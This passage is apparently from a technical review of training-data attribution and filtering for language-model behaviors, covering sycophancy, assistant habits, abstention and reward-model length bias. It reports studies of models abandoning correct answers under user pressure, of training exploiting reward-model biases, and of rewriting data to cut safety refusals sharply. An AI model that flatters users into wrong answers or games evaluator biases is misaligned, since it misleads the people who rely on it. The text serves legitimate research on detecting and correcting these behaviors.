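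### The same method on sycophancy

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied the same probe method to sycophancy in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. They asked multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" They counted a switch to a wrong answer as sycophantic. With 1,000 questions per challenge, the sycophancy rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

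Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 DPO pairs did not reduce sycophancy. A judge's preferences cannot explain this result, because the measure of sycophancy is whether a correct answer became incorrect. Either the probe missed the responsible pairs, or no small group of pairs was responsible.

Blank and colleagues argue for the second. Only 11 pairs contained a factual correction by the user, and none of these rewarded giving in to a false correction. An LLM judge rated about 6% of both the accepted and the rejected responses as agreeing with the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the accepted one 10.6% of the time. A developer who searched the data for sycophantic text would therefore have found little to remove, and much of that would have been in the rejected responses.

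The source of the responses mattered far more. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B in the same test. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on them with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates.

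A second selection method scores a pair by how much a system prompt describing the target behavior raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones, at least with OLMo's own training settings. The same method did increase sycophancy when applied to an older preference dataset, so it can work when the data contains pairs that promote the behavior.

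They found that about 75,000 random Qwen pairs were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy, and inferred that the signal is diffuse. But 75,000 is 60% of the Qwen pairs, so a random sample of that size would also contain about 60% of any small group of pairs responsible for the behavior, which might be enough to cause it. The failed selection and the effect of the teachers are better evidence that the signal is diffuse.

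### Habits that survive filtering

In the post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tested data filtering on seven habits that appear when OLMo 3 7B learns to act as an assistant. The habits included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. To reduce the compute needed for retraining, they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on 25,000 documents, about 1% of the original data. They ranked the documents for each habit with an LLM judge (Gemini 3 Flash), probes, other activation-based methods and influence functions, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results on 100 questions per habit.

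For every habit except refusal, the targeted removals generally did no better than random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", but removing the highest-ranked 10% of documents did not make the model validate feelings any less.

The researchers first checked their methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 examples, and GPT-4o graded the model retrained on the rest.

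| Method that chose the 6,000 examples | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0% |

Filtering with influence functions removed slightly more of the risky examples than filtering with activation similarity, but left twice as much misalignment. A method can therefore find more examples from the right source and still miss the ones that affect behavior most. The results also suggest that a null result from the judge or the probe deserves more weight than one from influence functions, which barely beat random removal even in this experiment.

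Two further experiments indicate that most of the seven habits do not depend on particular documents. The researchers deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. This experiment used no estimator, so a bad ranking cannot explain the lack of change. When they trained the model only on coding problems, all the habits except refusal still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent.

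Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had learned these habits earlier in training, as part of several assistant personas, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings them out. By contrast, filtering reduced refusal, and adding the highest-ranked refusal documents to the coding data brought it back.

The evaluator's scores partly measured whether the model behaved like an assistant. The model gave a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 49% afterwards. A model that goes off topic will rarely present both sides of a question, so it scores low on that habit for an irrelevant reason. This produced one false success, in which filtering with the probe seemed to remove references to ethical frameworks. That retrained model had hardly become an assistant, and it scored low on the other habits too.

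The post describes a fast, small-scale version of fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning might leave more for a filter to remove. The judge's ranking prompt may also have been a poor fit for some habits. Its criteria were signs of compliance, deference and hedging, which have little to do with bold text.

### Rewriting the same examples

Removal may also be too weak an intervention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares it with two alternatives, using abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) as the target behavior. The researchers used influence functions to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their effect on the log-probability of 300 short abstaining answers. They labeled the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking "helpful" or "harmful" according to their predicted effect on abstention. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions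 and replaced the responses with stock abstentions. All retraining runs for a given model used the same data order.

Deleting or upweighting the ranked examples had small, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Changing the weights or the number of examples did not help. Rewriting the examples worked in all four models. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions, as judged by a Qwen model that had no part in the ranking.

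| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Adding 1,600 refusals to a training set should increase refusals regardless of which examples are rewritten, so the random column is the important control. Rewriting random examples added at most 5.5 points, while rewriting the ranked ones added between 7 and 21. In OLMo2-1B, selecting examples to rewrite with influence functions also worked better than selecting them with TRAK, gradient size or a probe for unanswerable questions.

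A second experiment on safety refusals in OLMo2-7B gave a similar contrast. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the original model had a safety score of 84.1%. Deleting the "helpful" examples reduced it to 82.5%, while deleting random ones reduced it to 80.6%, so the ranking did not help with deletion. Replacing the responses to the "helpful" examples with stock phrases of compliance reduced the score to 41.6%, compared with 63.1% for random examples. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, however, the ranking gave little advantage, with scores of 33.4% after rewriting the "helpful" examples and 34.6% after rewriting random ones.

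The rewriting results show that the ranking identifies questions where a new response has a large effect, which is useful to a developer who wants to change the model. They do not show that the original examples caused the behavior. An attribution score predicts the effect of giving an example's existing response more or less weight, and that prediction mostly failed.

Reversing labels also changed behavior more than removing examples in the preference experiments. Goodfire reduced harmful compliance more by swapping labels than by deleting the pairs, and reversing the Qwen labels nearly eliminated sycophancy. One likely reason is that similar examples remain after a removal and can still reinforce the same behavior, whereas a reversed example counteracts them.

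### A false signal without an evaluator

Nautiyal's frobnitz experiment, in which extra reward for some early responses reinforced a nonsense token, shows that attribution can appear to work for reasons unrelated to the behavior or to any evaluator. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the rewarded responses lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the token by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing an equal number of other responses had no effect, so the rewarded responses were a real cause of the token that attribution could identify.

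The table shows what share of the highest-ranked responses had earned the extra reward when the researcher scored whole training steps.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted estimator | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient size alone did about as well as attribution, though a developer who saw only the first and last rows would probably conclude that attribution had worked. Under GRPO, a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward contributes nothing to training. The planted bonus created differences in reward, so the steps that contained it had larger gradients. Among the early steps that had trained the model, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. This was partly unavoidable because all the responses in a step shared one gradient, so no method could tell them apart.

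When Nautiyal scored responses separately, fluency was the misleading signal. By then the model had learned the behavior so well that it gave responses without the token a lower probability, so fluency was almost a proxy for the behavior label. This artifact could be harder to notice with an open-ended behavior, because an LLM judge biased toward fluent text might rate the same examples highly.

The strength of the planted behavior also varied by chance. The three models trained under identical settings produced the token on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. A developer who retrained only once after removing some irrelevant data could see the rate drop from 100% to 40% and wrongly credit the removal. Nautiyal recommends using several seeds and several batches of responses, with gradient size and fluency as baselines that any attribution method should beat.

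### Relevance is a different question

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes ask a judge whether the retrieved examples look relevant instead. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoRIF* for a method that compresses stored gradients so that influence functions need fewer resources. For 1,000 prompts per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the top training example from their method with the top one from an older method, LoGRA. On a scale of 1 to 5, the new method's examples averaged 3.04 against LoGRA's 2.49 for OLMo 3 7B, and 2.91 against 2.24 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

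The scale measures topical closeness. A score of 3 means the training example shares the prompt's broad topic. Li and colleagues present these grades as evidence that the examples are useful for people to inspect, and test causal influence separately. In one such test, they removed each of 50 training sequences in turn from a small GPT-2 dataset and repeated the process with 50 seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.40 for their method and 0.36 for LoGRA.

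They also removed the highest-ranked 25% of a larger dataset. This raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the chosen texts by 13.1 with their ranking and 12.7 with LoGRA's. When they removed only 1%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. All the retraining used GPT-2, so it is unknown whether the examples the judge preferred for the two large models had more influence on those models.

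A document's relevance to a fact can differ sharply from its influence on a model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* compares gradient methods with BM25, a standard keyword search. BM25 selected 76% of the documents that annotators had marked as supporting the facts in question. Removing all the documents it selected lowered accuracy by 15 points, less than removing those selected by TRAK or by influence functions. Some of the influential documents taught the general form of an answer rather than the particular fact, so a judge of relevance would probably have given them low grades.

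### Telling the failures apart

When filtering does no better than random removal, the estimator may have missed the responsible examples, or there may be no small group of them. To see why one test can't distinguish these, let $E$ be the total effect of the dataset on the behavior and $q$ the share of the data removed. If effects add up, random removal eliminates $qE$ on average. If the removed examples carry a share $h$ of the total effect, then

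$$\Delta_M = (h - q)\,E$$

The result is zero whenever $h = q$. This happens if the estimator ranks examples no better than chance, or if every example contributes equally, because then even a perfect ranking has $h = q$. In the sycophancy experiment, DPO raised the rate by 20 points. If that rise had been spread evenly over 260,000 pairs, removing any 60,000 would have lowered the rate by about 4.6 points, or less if the remaining pairs could compensate.

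Adding examples with a known effect helps distinguish these two cases. If the evaluator is biased, the test instead appears to succeed.

| Check | Biased evaluator | Poor estimator | Behavior spread thinly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted against random removal, graded by the same evaluator | Larger drop | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The same retrained models, graded by an instrument without the bias | Much smaller drop | No clear difference | No clear difference |
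| Known culprits mixed into the data and ranked | Found, if they affect the score | Missed | Found |

The planted examples should resemble the suspected cause. In Rosser and Lee's test, the planted examples were risky financial advice, which is conspicuous and made up half of the dataset, so finding them does not prove that a method would find a few dozen subtly flattering replies. A better test would vary how subtle and how frequent the planted examples are, and find when the method begins to miss them.

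A developer can also change the data without using a ranking, by removing one source or topic at a time. If removing one source eliminates most of a behavior that the estimator could not trace, the estimator failed to detect the cause. If each removal has an effect roughly in proportion to the amount of data removed, the cause is probably spread across the data. Removing random blocks would not distinguish these cases, because each block would contain a similar share of the examples responsible. If the behavior survives the removal of every plausible source, as bold text did, its cause probably lies in an earlier stage of training.

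Filtering may also work without moving the score if the judge hardly reacts to changes in the trait, as was the case for most judges of scientific overclaiming. Including a few models whose behavior is known to differ is a useful check that the evaluator can detect a difference of the expected size. For some habits, such as bold text or a stock phrase, counting occurrences is better than using any judge.

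These failures can occur together, and one combination is especially hard to detect. Suppose each example in a dataset contributes only a little to helpfulness, while long answers come mainly from one source and the evaluator gives longer answers higher scores. Attribution will correctly find the long answers, and removing them will lower the evaluator's score far more than removing random examples, so the retraining test will look like a clear success. Planted examples would not reveal the problem, because the estimator is working. Only scoring the same retrained models again, with a measure that length doesn't affect, would show that helpfulness had hardly changed.

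## Ways to reduce the evaluator's share and their limits

A developer can correct the evaluator, correct the attribution scores, or choose a target that needs no evaluator. Averaging several evaluators also helps, but only against errors they don't share.

### Correcting the evaluator for a known feature

If a reward model overvalues length, the simplest correction is to subtract a fixed penalty per character. A more flexible method uses locally weighted regression to fit a smooth curve to the average reward at each length, then subtracts that curve from the rewards. Neither method requires retraining the reward model.

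Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit the reward model's internal activations instead. They chose five features that a program can compute: the numbers of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt. Using 500 benchmark comparisons, they measured how strongly each neuron's activation at the end of a response correlated with each feature. When the model scored a new response, they fixed the most strongly correlated neurons at their median activations, so those neurons could not make one response score higher than another. The edit covered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and less than 0.1% in FsfairX, a larger one based on Llama 3.

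RM-Bench roughly indicates how much bias remained. The right answer has the more elaborate style in its easy pairs and the plainer style in its hard pairs, so a reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on both.

| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
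| Regression on length | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neuron editing | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Neuron editing narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs from 41 to 39 points for GRM and widened it slightly for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues count preserved accuracy on the easy pairs as an advantage of their method, but some of that accuracy came from the bias, so removing the bias should lower it. Regression on length nearly closed the gap for GRM and reversed it for FsfairX, which then did better when the plain answer was right.

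When Shinoda and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO on GRM's preferences, editing GRM beforehand raised the trained model's win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. GPT-4 Turbo judged these comparisons, and its bias toward longer answers may have lowered the penalty's score. The penalty did best when the win rate was adjusted for length.

Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the reward model's last hidden state. To find the direction for length, they averaged the hidden states $h$ for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a vector $p$ of length one. If the final layer is linear with weights $w$, removing this direction changes the reward to

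$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

This method also applies a penalty, but to the model's internal representation of verbosity instead of a character count. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

The same method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce the reward models' agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or making something else worse. The reward models apparently represent the two kinds of agreement in overlapping ways, so removing the bias also removes some of the legitimate agreement.

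A correction can also reduce bias by the usual measure without reducing the bias that affects attribution. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested locally weighted regression on the same five reward models. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and for three models the correlation changed from positive to negative. Attribution depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so the correction made the relevant bias slightly worse on average. The fitted curve probably reflected differences between prompts, so a developer should estimate the correction from responses to the same prompt.

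### When removing one bias exposes another

Removing one bias can make an attribution score less accurate if that bias was cancelling another. Suppose an evaluator's score adds half a point per unit of length and half a point per unit of expressed confidence to a reply's helpfulness. A training dialogue teaches a model to drop its hedges, which makes its replies shorter (−0.20), more confident (+0.20) and slightly less helpful (−0.02). The dialogue's attribution score is −0.02 − 0.10 + 0.10, or −0.02, which matches its true effect on helpfulness. If the developer removes only the length bias, the score becomes +0.08, and a filter that drops harmful examples will keep the dialogue.

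*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a possible case of this in reinforcement learning. The experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B on the reward from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty for length. Each row of the table averages four training runs.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Length in tokens | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
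| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the model became more confident and answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to those of the original model, so the penalty caused the change. The paper attributes this to training exploiting the reward model's bias toward confidence once length no longer raised the reward. That is plausible, since hedges add words, but the experiment did not test whether confidence had a greater effect on the reward under the penalty. Confidence also rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way. The 95% interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

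Retraining on the data that attribution ranks highest is a form of optimization, although attribution alone is not. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed the bias, shifted it to another feature or removed part of the trait being measured, even when the true quality of every response is known. In the proof, the reward model, correction and test responses stay the same, and changing only the starting language model can produce each of these outcomes. To tell them apart, a developer has to train against the corrected reward, or at least use it to select responses, and then measure both real quality and the features that the correction did not target. None of the 30 published works surveyed in the paper reported all of this.

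The paper also suggests applying only a fraction of a correction to find out why it made the outcome worse. If some fraction improves real quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information. For attribution, computing the rankings for several fractions takes only arithmetic, but testing each one requires retraining.

### Subtracting the feature from the attribution scores

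Correcting the evaluator does not remove distortions that the estimator adds. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) used three estimators to choose the best 10% of the same human preference pairs. The preferred response was the shorter one in 81% of the pairs chosen by TracIn, 57% of those chosen by influence functions and 45% of those chosen by TRAK, compared with 40% in a random selection. These figures come from a single run, and shorter responses may be overrepresented partly because those pairs really were more useful, but the differences between the three estimators' figures come from the estimators themselves.

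The length of the text whose probability serves as the target can also affect influence scores. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025), tasks with shorter answers received higher average influence scores in six of seven cases. The correlation between answer length and score was close to zero for individual examples (−0.08), so this matters mainly when a developer compares scores for different tasks.

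A developer can correct the finished attribution scores instead of the evaluator. They compute a second attribution score, $I_Q$, for every training example, using the length of the sampled responses as the target. This requires only one more target gradient and no learned evaluator. If the size of the bias $b$ is known, subtracting $b\,I_Q$ from each original score is equivalent to correcting the evaluator.

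When $b$ is unknown, an obvious idea is to regress the scores $I_R$ on $I_Q$ over the training set and rank the examples by what is left. There seems to be no published test of this correction, so its merits have to be judged from the algebra. Leaving out noise, the slope of the regression is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(I_R, I_Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(I_Q)} = b + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Q}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the examples' effects on the trait and on length. The second term is real trait signal, and the regression removes it along with the bias. The corrected scores then correlate with the true effects $I_T$ at $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, however large the bias was. The table compares this with the uncorrected scores, using the earlier figures of $b = 0.5$, $\sigma_T = 0.04$ and $\sigma_Q = 0.10$.

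| Correlation $\rho$ between effects on trait and length | Accuracy of uncorrected scores | Accuracy after regression |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Regression helps a lot when the examples that lengthen replies are mostly padding, but it does harm when examples make replies both longer and better, as worked solutions might.

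Regression can improve the ranking and still leave examples in the wrong order. In the earlier example with dialogues A, B and C, it estimates $b$ as 0.27 instead of 0.5, because the dialogue that lengthens replies most is also the least helpful. It correctly puts A first but still ranks B above the more helpful C. Subtracting $0.5\,I_Q$ would recover the true order. Scoring pairs of responses that differ only in padding is therefore a better way to measure $b$ than estimating it from the attribution scores.

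The scores also cannot show whether length is a nuisance or part of how a dialogue helps. Training on worked solutions might improve answers because it makes the model write out more steps. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* illustrates the general problem with a medical example. The correlations among sodium intake, energy intake and blood pressure can be identical whether sodium intake distorts the relation between the other two or is the route by which energy intake affects blood pressure.

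Noise in $I_Q$ is a further problem because adjusting for an imperfect measure removes only part of the confounding, as Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) showed in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. If 30% of the variance in the estimated $I_Q$ is noise and $\rho$ is zero, regression raises the accuracy of the scores from 0.62 to 0.83 rather than to 1. A large dataset makes the leftover bias easier to mistake for a finding. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, the false positive rate approached 100% in some cases with large samples and moderately reliable measures. A developer who tests whether "warm" dialogues improve helpfulness after adjusting for length could therefore find a highly significant effect that is only the remaining length bias.

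### Using a direction inside the model

Kowal and colleagues replace the evaluator's score with a reading of the model's own activations. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to a direction $v$ in the activations $a_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$. For personality traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic", researchers call this direction a persona vector. They usually find it much as Goodfire found its probe, by comparing average activations on responses with and without the trait. The target function is then $v \cdot a_\ell(x;\theta)$, how strongly the model's activations on a test text $x$ point in that direction. Concept Influence puts this target into the influence function:

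$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot a_\ell(x;\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

As before, a positive score means that training on $z$ strengthens the trait, at least as the direction measures it.

Simplifying the formula gives two faster methods, Projection Difference and Vector Filter. Kowal and colleagues substitute the identity matrix for the Hessian and for the matrix that describes how a change learned on one text carries over to another. This leaves the product of $v$ with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Projection Difference approximates that gradient by the difference between the activations on the training response and on the response the model would have written itself. Vector Filter omits the model's own response and measures how far the training text's activations point along $v$, so it can give a high score to text that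 the model would have written anyway and has little to learn from.

The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 training examples. The times for the two gradient methods exclude the time spent computing the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 s | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 s | 8.2 |
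| Vector Filter | 57 s | 20.4 |

The twentyfold speedup thus belongs to Vector Filter, while Concept Influence takes as long as ordinary influence functions.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues built four datasets in which half of the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in math. Training on such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had an LLM judge rate how evil the new model's answers were. On all four datasets, the rating fell more when they removed examples ranked by Concept Influence than by ordinary influence functions. Vector Filter was competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples in the math dataset.

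They also tried OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations. Training on all of it raised a Qwen model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. Part of the lower rating may come from training on less data, since the rating generally rose with the amount used. Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions on the smallest selections but better on those above 10% of the data.

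Using a direction as the target makes the ranking depend less on the wording of one reply. One test reply about violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Influence functions highlighted training data about legal terms and tax relief for that reply, while Concept Influence highlighted data about crime and oppression. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, so the choice of target changed the rankings considerably.

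But a direction can also be biased. If $v$ is the sum of a direction for the trait and $c$ times a direction for an irrelevant feature, the attribution score splits into the same two parts, as it does for a biased evaluator. This could happen with data like that in *Reward Bias Substitution*, which analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. A sycophancy direction computed from such responses would partly be a direction for brevity unless the developer first matched the two groups on length. An LLM judge also decided which responses took the poster's side, so removing the evaluator from the target may only move it to an earlier step.

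Directions for different traits can also overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the vectors for opposite traits pointed in nearly opposite directions, as they should, but that some vectors for supposedly separate traits were correlated. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure could not extract a direction for some traits, although borrowing one from a related fine-tuned model could work. A training example may also shift the activations along $v$ without changing what the model writes. *PERSONA* tested whether its vectors influence behavior by adding them to the activations and checking whether the responses changed. This is the right kind of test, but it still relied on an evaluator model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score the responses.

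### Checkable outcomes and human ratings

Some outcomes can be checked with little or no judgment, such as whether code passes its tests, whether a math answer is right, or whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The policy gradient requires only a number, so these checks can replace the evaluator in both the target and the final measurement.

These checks also have errors, mostly because they cover only part of the trait. In the length-penalty experiment, TriviaQA and MMLU both tested knowledge, but the model had to produce its own answers in TriviaQA, while it chose from a list in MMLU. TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and MMLU accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who had used only MMLU would have concluded that the penalty was harmless. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also graded the TriviaQA answers by deciding whether each one matched the reference. Stylistic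 preferences have less room to affect this task than they do when grading helpfulness, but it still requires judgment.

People can rate responses when no program can check the behavior. The main limit is the number of ratings needed. If about half of a model's answers are acceptable, detecting a change of 10 percentage points between two models at two standard errors requires rating about 200 answers from each. That takes 13 hours at two minutes per answer. Detecting a change of 2 points requires 5,000 answers from each model and 330 hours. Human ratings are therefore practical for measuring one retrained model against its control, but rarely for computing the attribution scores themselves.

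A developer can reduce the cost by combining human grades with a judge's. The judge grades every answer, people grade a random sample of them, and the developer subtracts the judge's grade from the human grade for each sampled answer, then adds the average difference to the judge's overall average. This corrects the judge's average error relative to the human raters. The developer needs a separate sample for each model, because a judge biased toward long replies will favor the model that writes them.

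Human raters have biases too, so they should check specific claims or try out the advice instead of choosing the answer they prefer. They also should not know which answers came from the retrained model.

### A procedure for reporting a ranking

No single correction is enough, but a developer can show how far a ranking depends on the evaluator:

1. Choose at least two evaluators with different base models and different training data. If possible, include one method that is not a language model, such as an automatic check or a set of human ratings.
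2. Compute a ranking from each evaluator with the same estimator, and repeat each one with fresh responses to see how much it varies by chance.
3. Report the correlation between the rankings, and how many examples they share above the cut-off that will decide which data to remove. Give the same figures for the repeated rankings. If each evaluator's ranking is repeatable but the two rankings disagree, the evaluators are responsible. Where the budget allows, fill in the full attribution matrix with a second behavior.
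4. Compute rankings for length, expressed confidence and agreement with the user as well. If the helpfulness ranking closely resembles one of these, read the examples they share before removing anything.
5. Fix the list of examples to remove, then retrain with several random seeds, alongside controls that lose the same number of random examples. If the claim is meant to hold for more than one model, repeat this with a starting model from another family.
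6. Measure the retrained models with an instrument that had no part in the ranking. This excludes any judge that labeled the responses behind a direction, tuned a correction or chose the test prompts, since its preferences could already have affected which examples were removed. Report the changes in length, confidence and agreement next to the main result, so that readers can see what else the removal changed.
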